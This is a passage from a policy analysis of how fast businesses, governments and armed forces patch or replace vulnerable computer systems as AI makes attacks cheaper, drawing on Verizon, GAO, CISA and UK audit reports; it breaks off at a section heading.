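Defenders don't seem to have become slower at fixing each flaw. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) reports a median of nine days from detecting a flaw to fixing it in both years, though this again leaves out flaws that nobody fixed. But the number of cases Qualys tracked rose by 78%, to 527 million. About 184 million were still open after four weeks, compared with 80 million the year before.

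Abbasi, who works at Qualys, concludes that more staff and better tools cannot close the gap, and that organisations need automated repair. Qualys sells automated repair, and its own data give some reason to doubt this conclusion. Ordinary improvements kept up between the first and third years of its study, when the number of cases more than quadrupled but the share still open after four weeks fell from 45% to 27%.

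Even at their best, organisations fix only 30–40% of cases in the first week after detection. Verizon, quoted by the security company runZero, suggests that this may be a "speed of light" for patching. But that limit would apply to current procedures, in which people test and approve each change, and it does not show how fast organisations could patch with different ones.

All these data end in autumn 2025, before Mythos Preview and the rise in published flaws that followed it. More published flaws do not necessarily create much more urgent work, because attackers use few of them. Qualys counted 48,172 new vulnerabilities in 2025 and found only 357 that were remotely exploitable, had working demonstration code, and had been exploited by attackers. But it is hard to predict which flaws attackers will use. Organisations fixed only about 12% of cases before CISA listed the flaw.

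### What holds up a patch

An organisation can't patch a machine it has forgotten. In March 2017 the credit agency Equifax learned of a serious flaw in Apache Struts, a tool for building web applications, and patched its systems within days but missed one old application. Attackers got in through it in May and took records on about 148 million Americans before Equifax noticed at the end of July. Murphy and Stone explain that Equifax relied on employees to remember which software ran where. Auditors had told the company years earlier to compile an accurate inventory and automate its patching, but it had not done so.

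If the organisation does know about the machine, it usually has to test the patch, because a faulty one can stop the business just as an attack can. Many patches also require a restart. For a shop's website this may mean a few minutes offline at night, but other systems are in use around the clock.

Many organisations also have to wait for a supplier, and sometimes for that supplier's own supplier. The fix for the Heartbleed flaw in 2014 was simple, and operators of ordinary web servers could install it quickly. But manufacturers had also built the flawed code into industrial control systems and network equipment, and their customers had to wait weeks while each manufacturer rebuilt and tested its software. Customers whose manufacturer had gone out of business never received a fix.

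Industrial and medical equipment can have all these problems. A hospital cannot restart a ventilator while a patient depends on it, and some factories run continuously between planned shutdowns. If a plant shuts down once a year, a patch released on a random day waits six months on average, even if the engineers are ready to install it. The equipment may also outlast its maker's support by many years.

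There is less evidence on how often attackers use such equipment to get in. In Verizon's data, attackers got in by exploiting flaws in 38% of breaches in manufacturing and 20% in healthcare. These figures include office computers and web servers as well as machinery, so they don't measure how much unpatched equipment contributes.

### A Linux fix that took four weeks to arrive

In autumn 2026 a flaw in Linux's networking code showed how long customers may wait for a fix they can install. Most organisations get Linux as a distribution, a packaged version whose supplier adapts and tests each fix. Ubuntu and Red Hat are two of the largest distributions.

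Anthropic had found that an attacker could exploit the flaw over the internet without logging in. One of its unreleased models built an exploit that took complete control of a test server in 53 minutes, according to TecnoAndroid's *Kernel Linux, falla critica*. The exploit worked on servers that accept connections over several network paths at once. Security researcher Marcus Hutchins found about 2.1 million such servers on the internet.

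Linux's developers fixed the flaw in their own code on 5 October and released corrected stable versions by the middle of the month, according to IT-Administrator's *Kernel-Lücke*. Anthropic described its exploit on 27 October but did not publish it. Hackaday reports that Ubuntu and Red Hat still listed their systems as vulnerable on 31 October. Red Hat released patches for its main versions the next day, 27 days after the original fix. By then Debian and Amazon Linux also had patches, but Ubuntu had not given a date for its own.

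The suppliers had reasons for the delay. Ubuntu's *Fixes available in -proposed pocket for CVE-2026-98432* says its developers were testing the fix on more than 2,000 certified servers and devices. Customers willing to test it themselves could install it early. Red Hat rated the flaw 5.9 out of 10, while the Linux developers rated it 9.8. Red Hat considered it much less urgent because an attack depends on precise timing. But a mistimed attempt only breaks one connection, so an attacker can keep trying.

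Ubuntu later released its patch too, and TecAdmin's *CVE-2026-98432* warns that the patch protects a server only after a restart. Linux's code is public, so a capable attacker could have studied the fix from 5 October, weeks before most Ubuntu and Red Hat customers could install it. Hutchins saw scans that seemed to target the flaw, but Hackaday knew of no mass exploitation. An organisation's time to remediate starts only when it has a fix to install, so that measure excludes this wait.

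### Why weak security used to be affordable

Some organisations are slow even when nothing prevents them from patching. Murphy and Stone cite a UK government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks. They think many trailing-edge organisations have made a fairly sensible bet that they won't be seriously attacked. There were too few skilled attackers to reach them all, partly because many people with the skills could earn a good living legally and the police caught some of the others. After a year without a serious attack, managers had no reason to spend more.

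AI could make this a bad bet by lowering the cost of the marginal attack, meaning the next one that an attacker is considering. Let $p$ be the chance that an attack succeeds, $w$ the share of victims who pay, $R$ the ransom and $c$ the cost of an attempt. The attacker's expected profit is

$$p\cdot w\cdot R-c.$$

Verizon reports that 69% of ransomware victims did not pay, and that the median ransom was $139,875. If every victim who paid had paid the median, a successful attack would have brought in about $43,400 on average. The true average is probably higher, because a few very large ransoms would raise it.

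Suppose an attack on a small manufacturer has a 5% chance of success, so its expected income is about $2,170. If a skilled person's time costs $5,000 per attempt, the attacker loses about $2,830 on average and is better off leaving the company alone. If AI cuts the cost to $500, the attacker makes about $1,670 on average, so the manufacturer is now worth attacking even though its defences are no worse.

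A company can make itself unprofitable to attack by improving its security. If faster patching and better passwords cut the chance of success to 1%, the attacker's expected income falls to about $430, which is less than the attack costs. But if the cost later falls to $100, the chance would have to be below about 0.23% for the attack to lose money. As attacks get cheaper, a company has to keep improving its security to remain unprofitable to attack.

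The costs and chances of success in this example are invented, and AI may not lower every cost, since a gang still has to negotiate with victims and collect the money. But the AI-assisted attacks that UK officials described in late 2026 fit the argument quite well, because the attackers mostly tried old, easy openings on more targets. Murphy and Stone also expect AI to weaken the threat of arrest. Investigators often identify attackers by their habits and reused tools, and AI-written attacks may reveal less of both.

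### Can these organisations wait until attacks increase?

Murphy and Stone consider the objection that a company could still save money by waiting. Insured losses per cyber claim rose from about $60,000 in 2019 to about $100,000 in 2024, according to Verizon. A company with a 2% yearly chance of a $100,000 loss should spend at most $2,000 a year to remove the risk. If the chance rises to 10%, it can spend up to $10,000. On this view, the company should wait until attacks increase before raising its budget.

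One explanation is that security takes too long to improve. Equifax had been trying to modernise for two years before the attack and had missed several of its main goals. If attacks rise everywhere at once, thousands of companies will also compete for the same few specialists. This is a good reason to start early on slow work such as an inventory, but it does not show that every small company should spend heavily now.

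Murphy and Stone doubt that attackers will keep holding back for fear of provoking governments. More attackers would have to show restraint, and attackers can't always predict how much damage they will do. The group behind the 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel supplier, said it had not meant to cause the fuel shortages that followed.

Murphy and Stone think AI could also help defenders by reading logs and network traffic to keep an inventory up to date, which might have revealed Equifax's forgotten application. But someone has to fit such a tool to each company's network and pay to run it.

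Even a company that calculates its own risk correctly may spend too little on security, because other people bear much of the harm. In 2017, the WannaCry ransomware spread through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched two months earlier. It caused more than $4 billion in losses and disrupted Britain's National Health Service, although the attackers collected only about $250,000.

Murphy and Stone want governments to set minimum security standards and let people sue if a company fails to meet those standards and then loses their data. For smaller companies, which may not know about the law or be able to afford improvements, they suggest subsidised security checks. The right to sue covers stolen data, so it would do less about attacks that only stop a factory or hospital from working. Murphy and Stone hope companies forced to protect data would improve the rest of their security too.

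### Protection that someone else provides

If a small company uses a cloud service for email or accounting, the provider can patch the software for all customers at once. Murphy and Stone say this is much faster than waiting for each customer to install the patch. It may be the strongest reason to think that some trailing-edge organisations will catch up without becoming good at security.

Customers still have to choose safe settings. Verizon found that only 23% of companies that supply other organisations had fully fixed missing or badly configured multifactor authentication on their cloud accounts. This setting asks for a second proof of identity besides a password. Resolving half of the problems with weak passwords and excessive permissions took almost eight months.

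Automatic updates remove most of the delay for ordinary computers and phones, but users must trust whoever sends them. In October 2026 someone placed a malicious version of Anthropic's Claude Code extension in the marketplace of the code editor Cursor. Hackaday reports that users with automatic updates received it without doing anything. At most 5,000 people installed it in about eleven hours. For most small companies, this danger still seems smaller than that of leaving known flaws open for months.

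Organisations can protect equipment that nobody can patch through segmentation, which divides a network so that an intruder on an office computer cannot reach, say, the infusion pumps. A filter at the edge of the network can also block a particular attack. For the Linux flaw, Red Hat published a rule that drops the unusual packets the attack needs, but warned customers to test it first and not to use it in place of the patch. These measures can protect old equipment for years, but someone has to set them up and keep them working.

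Patching also doesn't prevent breaches that begin without a software flaw. Exploited flaws became the most common starting point for breaches in Verizon's latest data, rising from 20% to 31%, but runZero points out that the other 69% began in other ways, such as with a stolen password or a deceived employee.

Insurers could push companies to deal with both kinds of risk. An insurer can refuse cover, or charge more, if a company has no multifactor authentication or leaves serious flaws unpatched. It sees claims from many customers, so it can respond to a rise in attacks before a given company is hit. But it can't influence companies that don't buy cover, and it has little financial reason to prevent harm that its policies don't pay for, such as a cancelled operation at a hospital.

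## How quickly do governments replace old computer systems?

Governments depend on many systems that fast patching cannot protect, either because their suppliers no longer issue patches or because their flaws cannot be patched. Securing them means rebuilding or replacing the whole system. Past projects of this kind give some idea of how fast a government could harden itself against AI-assisted attacks.

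The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has followed their efforts to replace old computer systems for about a decade. In 2016 it found agencies using components at least 50 years old. Five agencies were running Microsoft operating systems from the 1980s and 1990s, more than ten years after Microsoft stopped supporting them.

Things had not improved much by July 2025, when GAO published *Agencies Need to Plan for Modernizing Critical Decades-Old Legacy Systems*. GAO asked 24 agencies which systems they most needed to modernise and picked out the 11 worst of the 69 they listed. These were between 23 and 60 years old and together cost about $754 million a year to run. Seven had known vulnerabilities that the agencies could not remove without modernising the system. One system that helps operate certain dams and power plants ran entirely on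 hardware and software that the suppliers no longer supported.

Age alone is a poor guide to how easy a system is to attack. One tax-processing system on the list was 51 years old but ran on six-month-old hardware. In GAO's previous review, in 2019, the Treasury rated the security risk of another 51-year-old system as moderately low, while the Department of Homeland Security gave the highest risk rating to a network whose hardware was no more than 11 years old. These are the agencies' own ratings, though, and GAO does not publish the details behind them.

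### What happened to the ten systems GAO picked in 2019

The 2019 review also identified the ten systems most in need of modernisation. The table shows the agencies' progress on modernising them by February 2025.

| Agency | Age in 2019, in years | Security risk, as rated by the agency | Modernisation finished or expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | 14 | Moderate | Finished in fiscal year 2020 |
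| Small Business Administration | 17 | Moderately high | Finished in April 2023 |
| Office of Personnel Management | 34 | Moderately low | Finished in September 2024 |
| Education | 46 | High | Expected September 2025 |
| Transportation | 35 | Moderately high | Expected 2026 |
| Interior | 18 | Moderately high | Expected August 2027 |
| Social Security Administration | 45 | Moderate | Expected 2027 or later |
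| Treasury | 51 | Moderately low | Expected 2028 |
| Health and Human Services | 50 | High | Expected by the end of fiscal year 2035 |
| Homeland Security | 8–11 | High | No date |

Agencies had finished three of the ten in nearly six years, and none of the three was one they had rated as high risk. They did somewhat better on the 65 systems from which GAO had chosen the ten. They had finished 28 of those, were working on 34 and had not started on three.

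This is far slower than patching. If agencies complete the same share of the remaining systems every year, the time $h$ in which they complete half of them follows from

$$\frac{37}{65}=2^{-5.7/h},$$

which gives about seven years. Completing 90% would take about 23 years. The agencies' own plans are more optimistic, with another 17 systems due by early 2027. To manage that, they would have to finish more than eight a year, after averaging about five.

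The estimate of seven years could be too low, because some agencies had begun work before 2019 and their projects took longer than this calculation assumes. It could also be too high, because agencies were naming the systems they most needed to modernise, and an ordinary office system is probably much easier to replace.

GAO's *Agencies Need to Develop Modernization Plans for Critical Legacy Systems* found in 2019 that only two of the ten systems had plans with all the key elements. By April 2024 the other eight agencies had written the plans GAO asked for, but most were still years from finishing modernization.

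### Taxes, aircraft and medical records

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) keeps individual taxpayers' data in a system called the Individual Master File. The software is written in an archaic programming language that requires specialist skills, and it cannot give staff a real-time view of a taxpayer's account. In January 2023 the Government Accountability Office (GAO) reported that a third of the agency's applications were legacy systems, the oldest 64 years old. GAO made nine recommendations, six of which involved setting dates for completing modernisation plans. The IRS agreed with all nine but had carried out none by April 2025.

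The IRS has also been slow to switch off systems it no longer wants. By December 2023 it had chosen 107 legacy systems for retirement but had specific plans to decommission only two. In its 2025 report, GAO listed two other tax-processing systems among the 11 worst but withheld their names. The Treasury was still working out what to release between 2027 and 2029 for one, and had no specific dates for the other.

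Replacing air traffic control systems is a larger job. In September 2024 GAO reported that 105 of the 138 systems it examined at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) were unsustainable or might become so, because parts were unavailable, fewer people knew the technology and air traffic was growing. The FAA could take years to set a replacement's cost and schedule, and then more than 12 years on average to complete it. At that pace, a replacement that took two years to plan, starting in 2026, would be finished in about 2040. Replacing a system urgently for security reasons would involve much the same steps, although an unsustainable system is not necessarily insecure.

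The Department of Veterans Affairs has spent more than two decades trying to modernise its medical records. It began in 2001 and abandoned three attempts because of poor planning, high costs and slow delivery. The fourth began in 2017, when the department decided to adopt a commercial product. It was first used in October 2020 and had reached five medical centres by the end of 2022. In April 2023 the department paused the rollout because veterans and clinicians said the system did not meet their expectations. A sixth site followed in March 2024, and that December the department announced it would resume work on four others.

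### Nobody knows how much of the British government's technology is legacy

British departments reported at least 228 legacy systems in March 2024, according to the National Audit Office's *Government cyber resilience* (2025). They rated 63 of these red, meaning that operational and security problems were both likely and serious. They had no fully funded plan to repair 120 of the 228.

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *State of digital government review* (2025) separately estimates that legacy systems make up 28% of technology in central government. The department surveyed public organisations and averaged their answers, which ranged from 10% to 60%. About 15% of respondents could not guess how much of their technology was legacy. The average could also mislead if it gave small organisations the same weight as large ones. Suppose one department has 1,000 systems, 10%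 of them legacy, and a small agency has ten, 60% of them legacy. The average of their answers is 35%, although only about 10.5% of their combined systems are legacy.

It is also unclear how fast the problem is growing. According to the review's summary, the share rose from 26% in 2023 to 28% in 2024, while according to its main text, the number of legacy systems rose by 26% in a year. Both could be true, but the repeated 26% may be a mistake. The increase may also reflect departments finding more of the legacy systems they already had.

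The government knows even less about how secure these systems are. In 2023 it began checking the defences of departments' most critical systems. Independent reviewers examined 58 of them and found significant gaps, for example in monitoring for attacks and keeping track of equipment. But the scheme left out legacy systems, because many of its recommended controls would not work on them. The auditors concluded that the government had not improved fast enough to meet its aim of being "significantly hardened" against cyberattack by 2025.

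The National Audit Office's *Digital transformation in government* (2023) counted 11 digital strategies in 25 years, all of which addressed legacy systems. Yet the Police National Computer, Britain's main database of criminal records, dates from 1974 and was still in use when that report appeared.

### Why the projects run late

An old program can be the only complete record of the rules it applies. Suppose a programmer added a line of code to a benefits system in 1983, after a court case, to treat certain widows differently. The team building the new system has to find that line, work out what it is for and ask a lawyer whether the rule still applies. If the team misses it, some people will get the wrong payment. The programmer has probably retired, and GAO says fewer and fewer people know COBOL, the language many such systems are written in. AI tools that explain or translate old code could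 shorten this work, but officials would still have to decide which rules are correct.

Money for a ten-year project usually has to be approved again every year or every few years. The Department of Health and Human Services moved the completion of its patient records project from 2030 to 2035 because of the funding available. The Defense Department wrote a plan in 2015 to replace a contract management system, but never carried it out because other priorities came first. The system is now 60 years old. In Britain, half of those surveyed for the digital review said that money for legacy systems frequently went to something else. The agency that licenses drivers, for example, had to use some of its modernisation money to adapt to new rules on electric vehicles.

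The US Congress set up a fund in 2017 to work around this problem. By April 2025 the fund's board had approved 69 projects worth just over $1 billion in total. The 24 largest agencies planned to spend about $83 billion in that year alone running the technology they already had.

Agencies also have to keep paying pensions and processing tax returns while they build the replacement. They often run the old and new systems side by side until they trust the new one, so they pay for both. Delays in a student aid project forced the US Education Department to keep one old system longer than planned, at an estimated cost of at least $26.5 million. During the overlap, attackers can target both systems and any connection between them. Modernising could therefore make an agency easier to attack for a while, even if the finished system is safer.

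These projects last longer than many people stay in their jobs. In 2023–24, one in three cybersecurity posts in British central government was vacant or held by a temporary worker. Departments found it easier to hire contractors than permanent staff, although the average contractor cost three times as much. Contractors also take what they have learned with them when they leave. Reorganisations can have a similar effect. After the US Energy Department moved responsibility for an old personnel system to another office, that office started revising the modernisation strategy.

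Buying the replacement adds delays. The US Transportation Department expects to replace its system for aeronautical information by 2030, but it will not draw up detailed schedules until it has hired a supplier. GAO also criticises the FAA for not always dividing its projects into manageable parts. An agency that replaces one part at a time gets some of the benefit early and can stop if a part does not work, whereas replacing everything at once keeps the old system fully in use until the end.

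### The year-2000 repairs

Governments have repaired old software on time before. Many programs stored only the last two digits of a year, so they would have confused 2000 with 1900. Agencies and companies around the world corrected these programs in the late 1990s, and few important services failed on 1 January 2000. The repairs show that large organisations can work through a great deal of old code when nobody can postpone the deadline, even if the danger was exaggerated. Sceptics argued that it was, because countries that had prepared little did not suffer much either.

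Most of this work repaired old systems without replacing them. Nine of the 11 systems on GAO's 2025 list were at least 30 years old, so they had been running since before 2000.

The task was also easier in some ways than defending against AI-assisted attacks. Programmers knew what kind of mistake to look for and could test a repair by setting a computer's clock forward. Nobody was looking for missed dates to exploit. A missed date might produce a wrong bill, which staff could correct, but an attacker can use a missed vulnerability to break into the whole system. New vulnerabilities also keep turning up, so the repair work has no end date.

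### Three days to patch

In June 2026, CISA ordered civilian federal agencies to patch the most dangerous flaws within three days. CISA (2026) cites AI as one reason, because it may further shorten the time between a patch's release and an attack. The directive builds on a 2021 order that required agencies to fix flaws on CISA's list of exploited vulnerabilities by set dates. Agencies had to report their progress but faced no penalty for missing a deadline, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*.

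The deadline now depends on whether outsiders can reach the system over the internet, whether attackers already use the flaw, whether they can automate the attack, and how much control it gives them. Less dangerous flaws get up to 60 days, and some can wait until the next major upgrade. Nextgov's *CISA directive revamps how agencies prioritize vulnerable systems* (2026) reports that only 1% of the cases at one large agency had to be fixed within three days, while more than 60% could wait for an upgrade. CISA chose three days over 24 hours because it thought agencies could meet that deadline.

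The three-day deadline is much shorter than Verizon's median of 43 days for fully fixing an exploited flaw, but agencies have a better chance of meeting it because it covers so few cases. Only data on actual patching times will show whether agencies have become faster.

Even agencies that meet the deadline may be too late for some attacks, since the Anthropic model that attacked Linux's networking code built its exploit in 53 minutes. The urgent group is small now, but its size depends on what attackers can automate. If AI agents learn to carry out attacks that now need a skilled person, CISA will have to move more flaws into the groups with short deadlines, and agencies will have more to patch at once.

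The directive does not apply directly to contractors, though many run systems for the government. CISA has told agencies to review their contracts with these companies, according to *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026). Cloud suppliers, however, will have to follow matching rules by 7 December 2026 under FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for federal use (FedRAMP, 2026).

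Patching deadlines help legacy systems least, because an agency cannot install a patch that does not exist. If the agency rarely upgrades the system, the next upgrade could be years away. President Trump's broader executive order of 2 June 2026 directs agencies to harden federal infrastructure against AI-enabled risks, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Such an order can quickly change what existing staff work on, but they will still have to find rules such as the widow's rule in the old code.

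### Shielding a system that nobody can replace yet

An agency can often make an old system harder to reach long before it can replace it. Officials at one US agency told GAO that some parts of a legacy system could not receive software updates, so they had cut the system off from the internet and the department's own network. The 2026 directive gives agencies a reason to do this because, according to the security company Tenable, it allows them more time to patch systems they take off the public internet.

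Shielding an old system can reduce risk more than replacing it sooner. Suppose, as an invented example, that attackers have a 10% chance of breaking into an old system each year, and the agency will need eight years to replace it. The chance of at least one break-in during that time is $1-0.9^8$, or about 57%. A shield that halves the yearly risk from the start reduces this to about 34%. If the agency instead finishes the replacement two years early, and the new system has a yearly risk of only 1%, the chance over the same eight years is about 48%.

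Isolation works best for systems that do not need to communicate much. Engineers may be able to run a dam from on site, but a tax system has to receive tax returns. An agency can put a newer program in front of a system like this to check each request before passing it on, but the old code stays in place and the new code may have its own flaws.

A shield also does little against an attacker who is already inside, for example with a stolen password. Security experts therefore recommend "zero trust", in which a system keeps checking users and requests even from inside its own network. Eight of the 11 systems on GAO's 2025 list could not do this without modernisation. The US government's 2023 cybersecurity strategy called for removing all such systems within a decade, or reducing the risk in other ways from any that could not be removed in that time.

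In Britain, the National Audit Office found that the responsible central government bodies had no detailed assessment of whether departments had isolated their old computer systems from the rest of their networks.

### Could an emergency make governments faster?

Most of these projects took place when delay had few immediate consequences, so they may be a poor guide to how fast a government could replace its systems if attackers were shutting down its services every week. Britain developed its NHS app during a crisis, and it became the most widely used app in the country. The Home Office also worked with the tax and benefits departments to automate residency checks for more than six million people, at what the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology calls "record pace". But these teams were building new services, which is easier than reproducing everything an old system does.

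The British Library is a less encouraging example. Attackers encrypted or destroyed many of its servers in October 2023. The library had a searchable version of its catalogue back online by January 2024, but it was still rebuilding its research services and computer systems a year after the attack, even though it had every reason to hurry and is much smaller than a tax agency.

An emergency would shorten some parts of a replacement project more than others. Suppose a replacement normally takes 12 years, with five spent waiting for money, approvals and contracts and seven spent building and testing. If the government removes all the waiting and cuts the rest by a third, the project still takes almost five years. Extra money cannot immediately produce people who understand a 50-year-old program, and a rushed system may fail in ways that do as much harm as an attack.

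Governments could take some services offline while they repair them, but only if people can manage without the service or staff can do the job by hand. In June 2024 an attack on a company that runs medical tests for hospitals in south-east London led two hospital trusts to postpone 10,152 outpatient appointments and 1,710 planned procedures.

Past projects are therefore a reasonable guide to how long full replacement would take, since even a large speed-up would leave many systems unfinished for years. They are a much weaker guide to shielding, because auditors have rarely measured how long it takes. The speed of shielding would depend largely on whether officials already knew which systems they had and how these were connected. The American directive requires agencies to identify all the equipment they manage and anything exposed to the internet. In Britain, the digital review found no comprehensive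 record of legacy systems even for central government, so in an emergency some departments would first have to find out what they needed to protect.

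## Can armed forces secure weapons and command systems in time?

A modern fighter aircraft depends on software to fly, find its targets and supply the pilot with oxygen. Armed forces therefore share civilian agencies' problem of old code that few people can repair, and a bad repair can also kill the crew. Most of the detailed public evidence comes from the United States, where auditors and military testers publish unclassified summaries of their findings.

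### Why weapons are slow to change

The US Defense Department usually decides what a new weapon must be able to do long before anyone uses it. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) criticises fixing these requirements before design begins, because the weapon may be obsolete when it arrives. The department also has to secure long-term funding for a weapon before it knows what the military needs, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026).

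Among the costliest programmes, the 43 that had delivered a first usable version took 11 years on average. Another 17 were expected to average just over 12 years. That estimate is probably too low, because it leaves out six programmes, most of them badly delayed, that had no new delivery date. Some projects deliver nothing. In late 2025 the Air Force's head of acquisition recommended cancelling OCX, a new control system for GPS satellites, after more than 13 years of work and $7 billion.

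Changes in security policy take just as long to reach the troops. GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018) explains that the department only added the ability to keep working under cyberattack to its main requirements policy for weapons in 2015. If a programme started that year and takes 12 years to deliver its first weapons, they will arrive in 2027.

A finished US military system still cannot go into use without a formal approval called an authority to operate. The programme office, which manages the weapon's development, first classifies the system by how serious a breach would be. It then chooses security controls, installs them and arranges an assessment. An authorising official decides whether the remaining cyber risk is acceptable. A large software change can mean repeating much of this process.

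Engineers also have to check that a change has not made the weapon unsafe. Officials from one programme told GAO that they were supposed to install patches within 21 days of release, but that fully testing a patch could take months. Some deployed systems can receive new software only at particular locations. If testing takes three months and a ship visits a suitable port every six months, a patch reaches the ship six months after release on average and nine months at worst.

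The military often cannot make the repair itself, because the contractor owns the code or is the only one who understands it. The Air Force needs Lockheed Martin staff to diagnose even some hardware faults in its F-22 fighters, according to the *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) from DOT&E, the Pentagon office that oversees the testing of weapons in realistic conditions.

Weapons also stay in service for decades. The Air Force has flown production F-22s since 2003 and now gives them new software every 12 to 18 months. It is fitting new engines and cockpit displays to the B-52, a bomber last built in 1962.

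### What testers achieved with simple tools

For its 2018 study, GAO read the reports of cybersecurity tests that the department ran between 2012 and 2017 on weapons in development, and interviewed officials from nine programmes. Nearly every major programme that went through operational testing in those years had flaws that an enemy could use to make a mission fail.

The testers seldom needed sophisticated methods. In one case, two people got into a system within an hour and had full control of it within a day. One team made a message appear on the operators' screens telling them to insert two quarters to continue. Testers guessed one administrator's password in nine seconds. Several programmes had installed commercial software without changing the default password, which the testers looked up online.

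Operators often did not notice test attacks. One test team worked undetected for several weeks. When another team rebooted a system to imitate an attack, the operators suspected nothing because the system often crashed. On a third system, the intrusion alarm detected the testers, but it was always red, so the operators had learned to ignore it.

Some programmes already knew about the flaws. One had fixed only 1 of the 20 that an earlier assessment had found, and the new test team used the same flaws to take control of the system. Officials said they had worked out a solution but a contractor's error had kept it out of the system. A better tool for finding flaws would have helped this programme little.

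Each of these examples comes from a single weapon, and each programme had a chance to fix the flaws before its weapon went into service. Some officials objected that the testers had more information than an enemy would. But an enemy can spend months or years on one target, while most tests lasted a few days to a few weeks, and one team had only 41 hours. The testers mostly imitated attackers of low to moderate skill and generally did not test industrial control systems, such as those that run a ship's engines.

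Secrecy makes it hard to know how much of this is still true. GAO did not name the weapons, and DOT&E puts the cyber results for aircraft such as the F-22 in classified reports. Today's danger may be smaller than the public record suggests if programmes have since fixed their flaws, or greater if the worst results are secret.

An attacker who can look up a default password does not need an advanced AI model. AI could matter more for the flaws that a 41-hour test misses. If many weapons still have basic flaws such as default passwords, their main protection is that attackers cannot easily reach them.

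### Contracts that did not ask for security

The department had improved somewhat by the time of GAO's follow-up report, *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2021). The programmes GAO reviewed had carried out or planned more cybersecurity tests during development than earlier programmes had. But contractors are responsible only for what their contracts say, and GAO found that some contracts had no cybersecurity requirements when awarded.

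GAO looked at five programmes: a radar, an anti-jammer, a ship, a ground vehicle and a missile. Defense Daily reports that three of the contracts had no cybersecurity requirements at first, and that none of the five set out criteria for judging whether the contractor had met such requirements. According to HSToday, contractors told GAO that requests for proposals often contained generic phrases such as "be cyber resilient". An engineer cannot tell from such a phrase whether the weapon should, for example, keep working without satellite navigation or shut down safely.

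In 2021, only the Air Force had guidance on how to write cybersecurity into weapons contracts, according to Nextgov's *Air Force Only Service to Develop Cybersecurity Requirements for Weapon Systems Contracts*.

The five programmes show a delay that better AI would not remove. If an AI model finds a flaw in a missile's code and the contract does not require the contractor to fix it, the government may have to negotiate and pay for the repair before anyone starts work. Five programmes are too few to show how common weak contracts were.

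### Are old weapons easier to attack?

The weapons that the Defense Department's own testers broke into were all still in development, so new equipment is not necessarily secure. It often has more software and connections than the equipment it replaces. A forty-year-old radio may have little or no effective encryption and still be hard to attack from another country.

Isolation is the most obvious reason. If a system has no outside connection, an attacker needs a person or a device to carry the attack in. This should be especially hard for AI agents, which work largely by trying something, reading the result and trying again. An attacker who cannot see what happened inside an isolated system has to get the attack right in advance, whereas the agent in the UK government's simulated attacks started with a connection to the network.

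Variety and secrecy also make weapons harder to attack. Anyone can download Linux and have an AI model search it for flaws, but few people can get the code of a missile. An attack developed for one missile may also not work on another. The armed force that owns a missile could have a model search its code long before an enemy sees it, provided the contractor hands the code over.

These protections are weaker than they look, because many weapons contain commercial and open-source software along with their own code. A flaw in a common program may therefore also exist in a warship. Officials told GAO in 2018 that programme offices might not know which industrial control systems their weapons contained. Secrecy hinders defenders too. Security rules stopped one test team from attacking a weapon through classified networks, and another team could not examine a contractor's network, although the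 weapon depended on it.

Several programme officials told GAO that their weapons were safer than other systems because they typically had no direct internet connection. GAO replied that an attacker might get in through a USB device, a disc, or a radio or radar receiver. Weapons may also share networks with logistics and personnel systems, or rely on an electrical system that is connected to the internet. A technician's maintenance laptop can carry malicious code into a weapon that has no network connection.

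Few other governments publish comparable test results, so evidence from elsewhere comes mostly from attacks that became public. Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz was not connected to the internet when the Stuxnet worm, discovered in 2010, damaged its centrifuges. The worm could travel on USB sticks, and researchers later traced early infections to Iranian companies outside the plant. Most experts think governments built it. Isolation did not stop the attackers, but they needed detailed knowledge of the plant's equipment and years of preparation.

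Armed forces can also limit the damage from a cyberattack by keeping backups for the systems they rely on. In February 2022, as Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, attackers disabled tens of thousands of modems on the American company Viasat's commercial satellite network, which Ukraine's armed forces also used. Victor Zhora, a senior Ukrainian cyber official, later said that the attack had not badly disrupted military communications because the forces had other ways to communicate.

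A manual fallback needs people who know how to use it, and modern forces may have fewer of them. GAO notes that the US Navy has tried for decades to shrink its crews, partly on the assumption that machines could do some of their work. If the software running those machines fails, a ship may not have enough sailors to do the work by hand. By 2018 the Defense Department had begun adding cyberattacks to large exercises in two areas of military work, to find out how units could complete a mission after losing some systems.

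### Nuclear command and control

Nuclear command and control consists of the sensors, communications and procedures that let a country's leaders order a nuclear strike and stop anyone else from ordering one. GAO reported in 2016 that a US system for sending messages to nuclear forces ran on a 1970s computer and used eight-inch floppy disks. The Air Force replaced the disks with solid-state storage in 2019, though much of the other hardware was still decades old. The officer in charge argued at the time that nobody could hack a machine without an internet address. This was probably too confident, because attackers can reach isolated systems indirectly, but a remote attacker would have found it hard to practise attacking such a machine.

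The United States is replacing most of its nuclear forces, including submarines and land-based missiles, and the communications that connect them to their commanders. A new aircraft, the E-130J, will relay orders to submarines at sea. GAO cannot publish when the aircraft will be ready because the date is classified.

Officials have good reasons to replace the old equipment. Spare parts run out and the people who understand it retire, and an old system may lack the encryption and monitoring that engineers would now build in. But new equipment may be easier to reach. Let $r$ be the chance that an attacker reaches a system in a given year and $v$ the chance that the attacker then finds a flaw good enough to take it over. The yearly chance of a successful attack is

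$$r\cdot v.$$

An old isolated system might have a 2% chance of being reached and a 90% chance of having a flaw the attacker can use, for a yearly risk of 1.8%. A new system with far better code could still have a slightly higher risk, 2%, if its connections raise the chance of being reached to 20% and the chance of a usable flaw falls only to 10%.

If AI models make attackers much better at finding flaws, $v$ might rise from 10% to 30% for the new system and from 90% to 100% for the old one. The new system's risk would then triple to 6%, while the old one's would only reach 2%. Better flaw-finding adds little risk to a system that relies on isolation, because its owner already had to assume that anyone who got in would succeed. All these figures are invented. Defenders could also use AI to lower $v$ for the new system by finding its flaws first.

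Engineers can replace old isolated systems with new equipment that has very few connections, and keep a simpler, separate channel as a backup. This costs more and makes the equipment harder to update, since patches also have to cross the gap between it and other networks. The added expense and inconvenience are probably justified for nuclear forces, because a false warning or a lost order could be catastrophic.

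### Have recent reforms made a difference?

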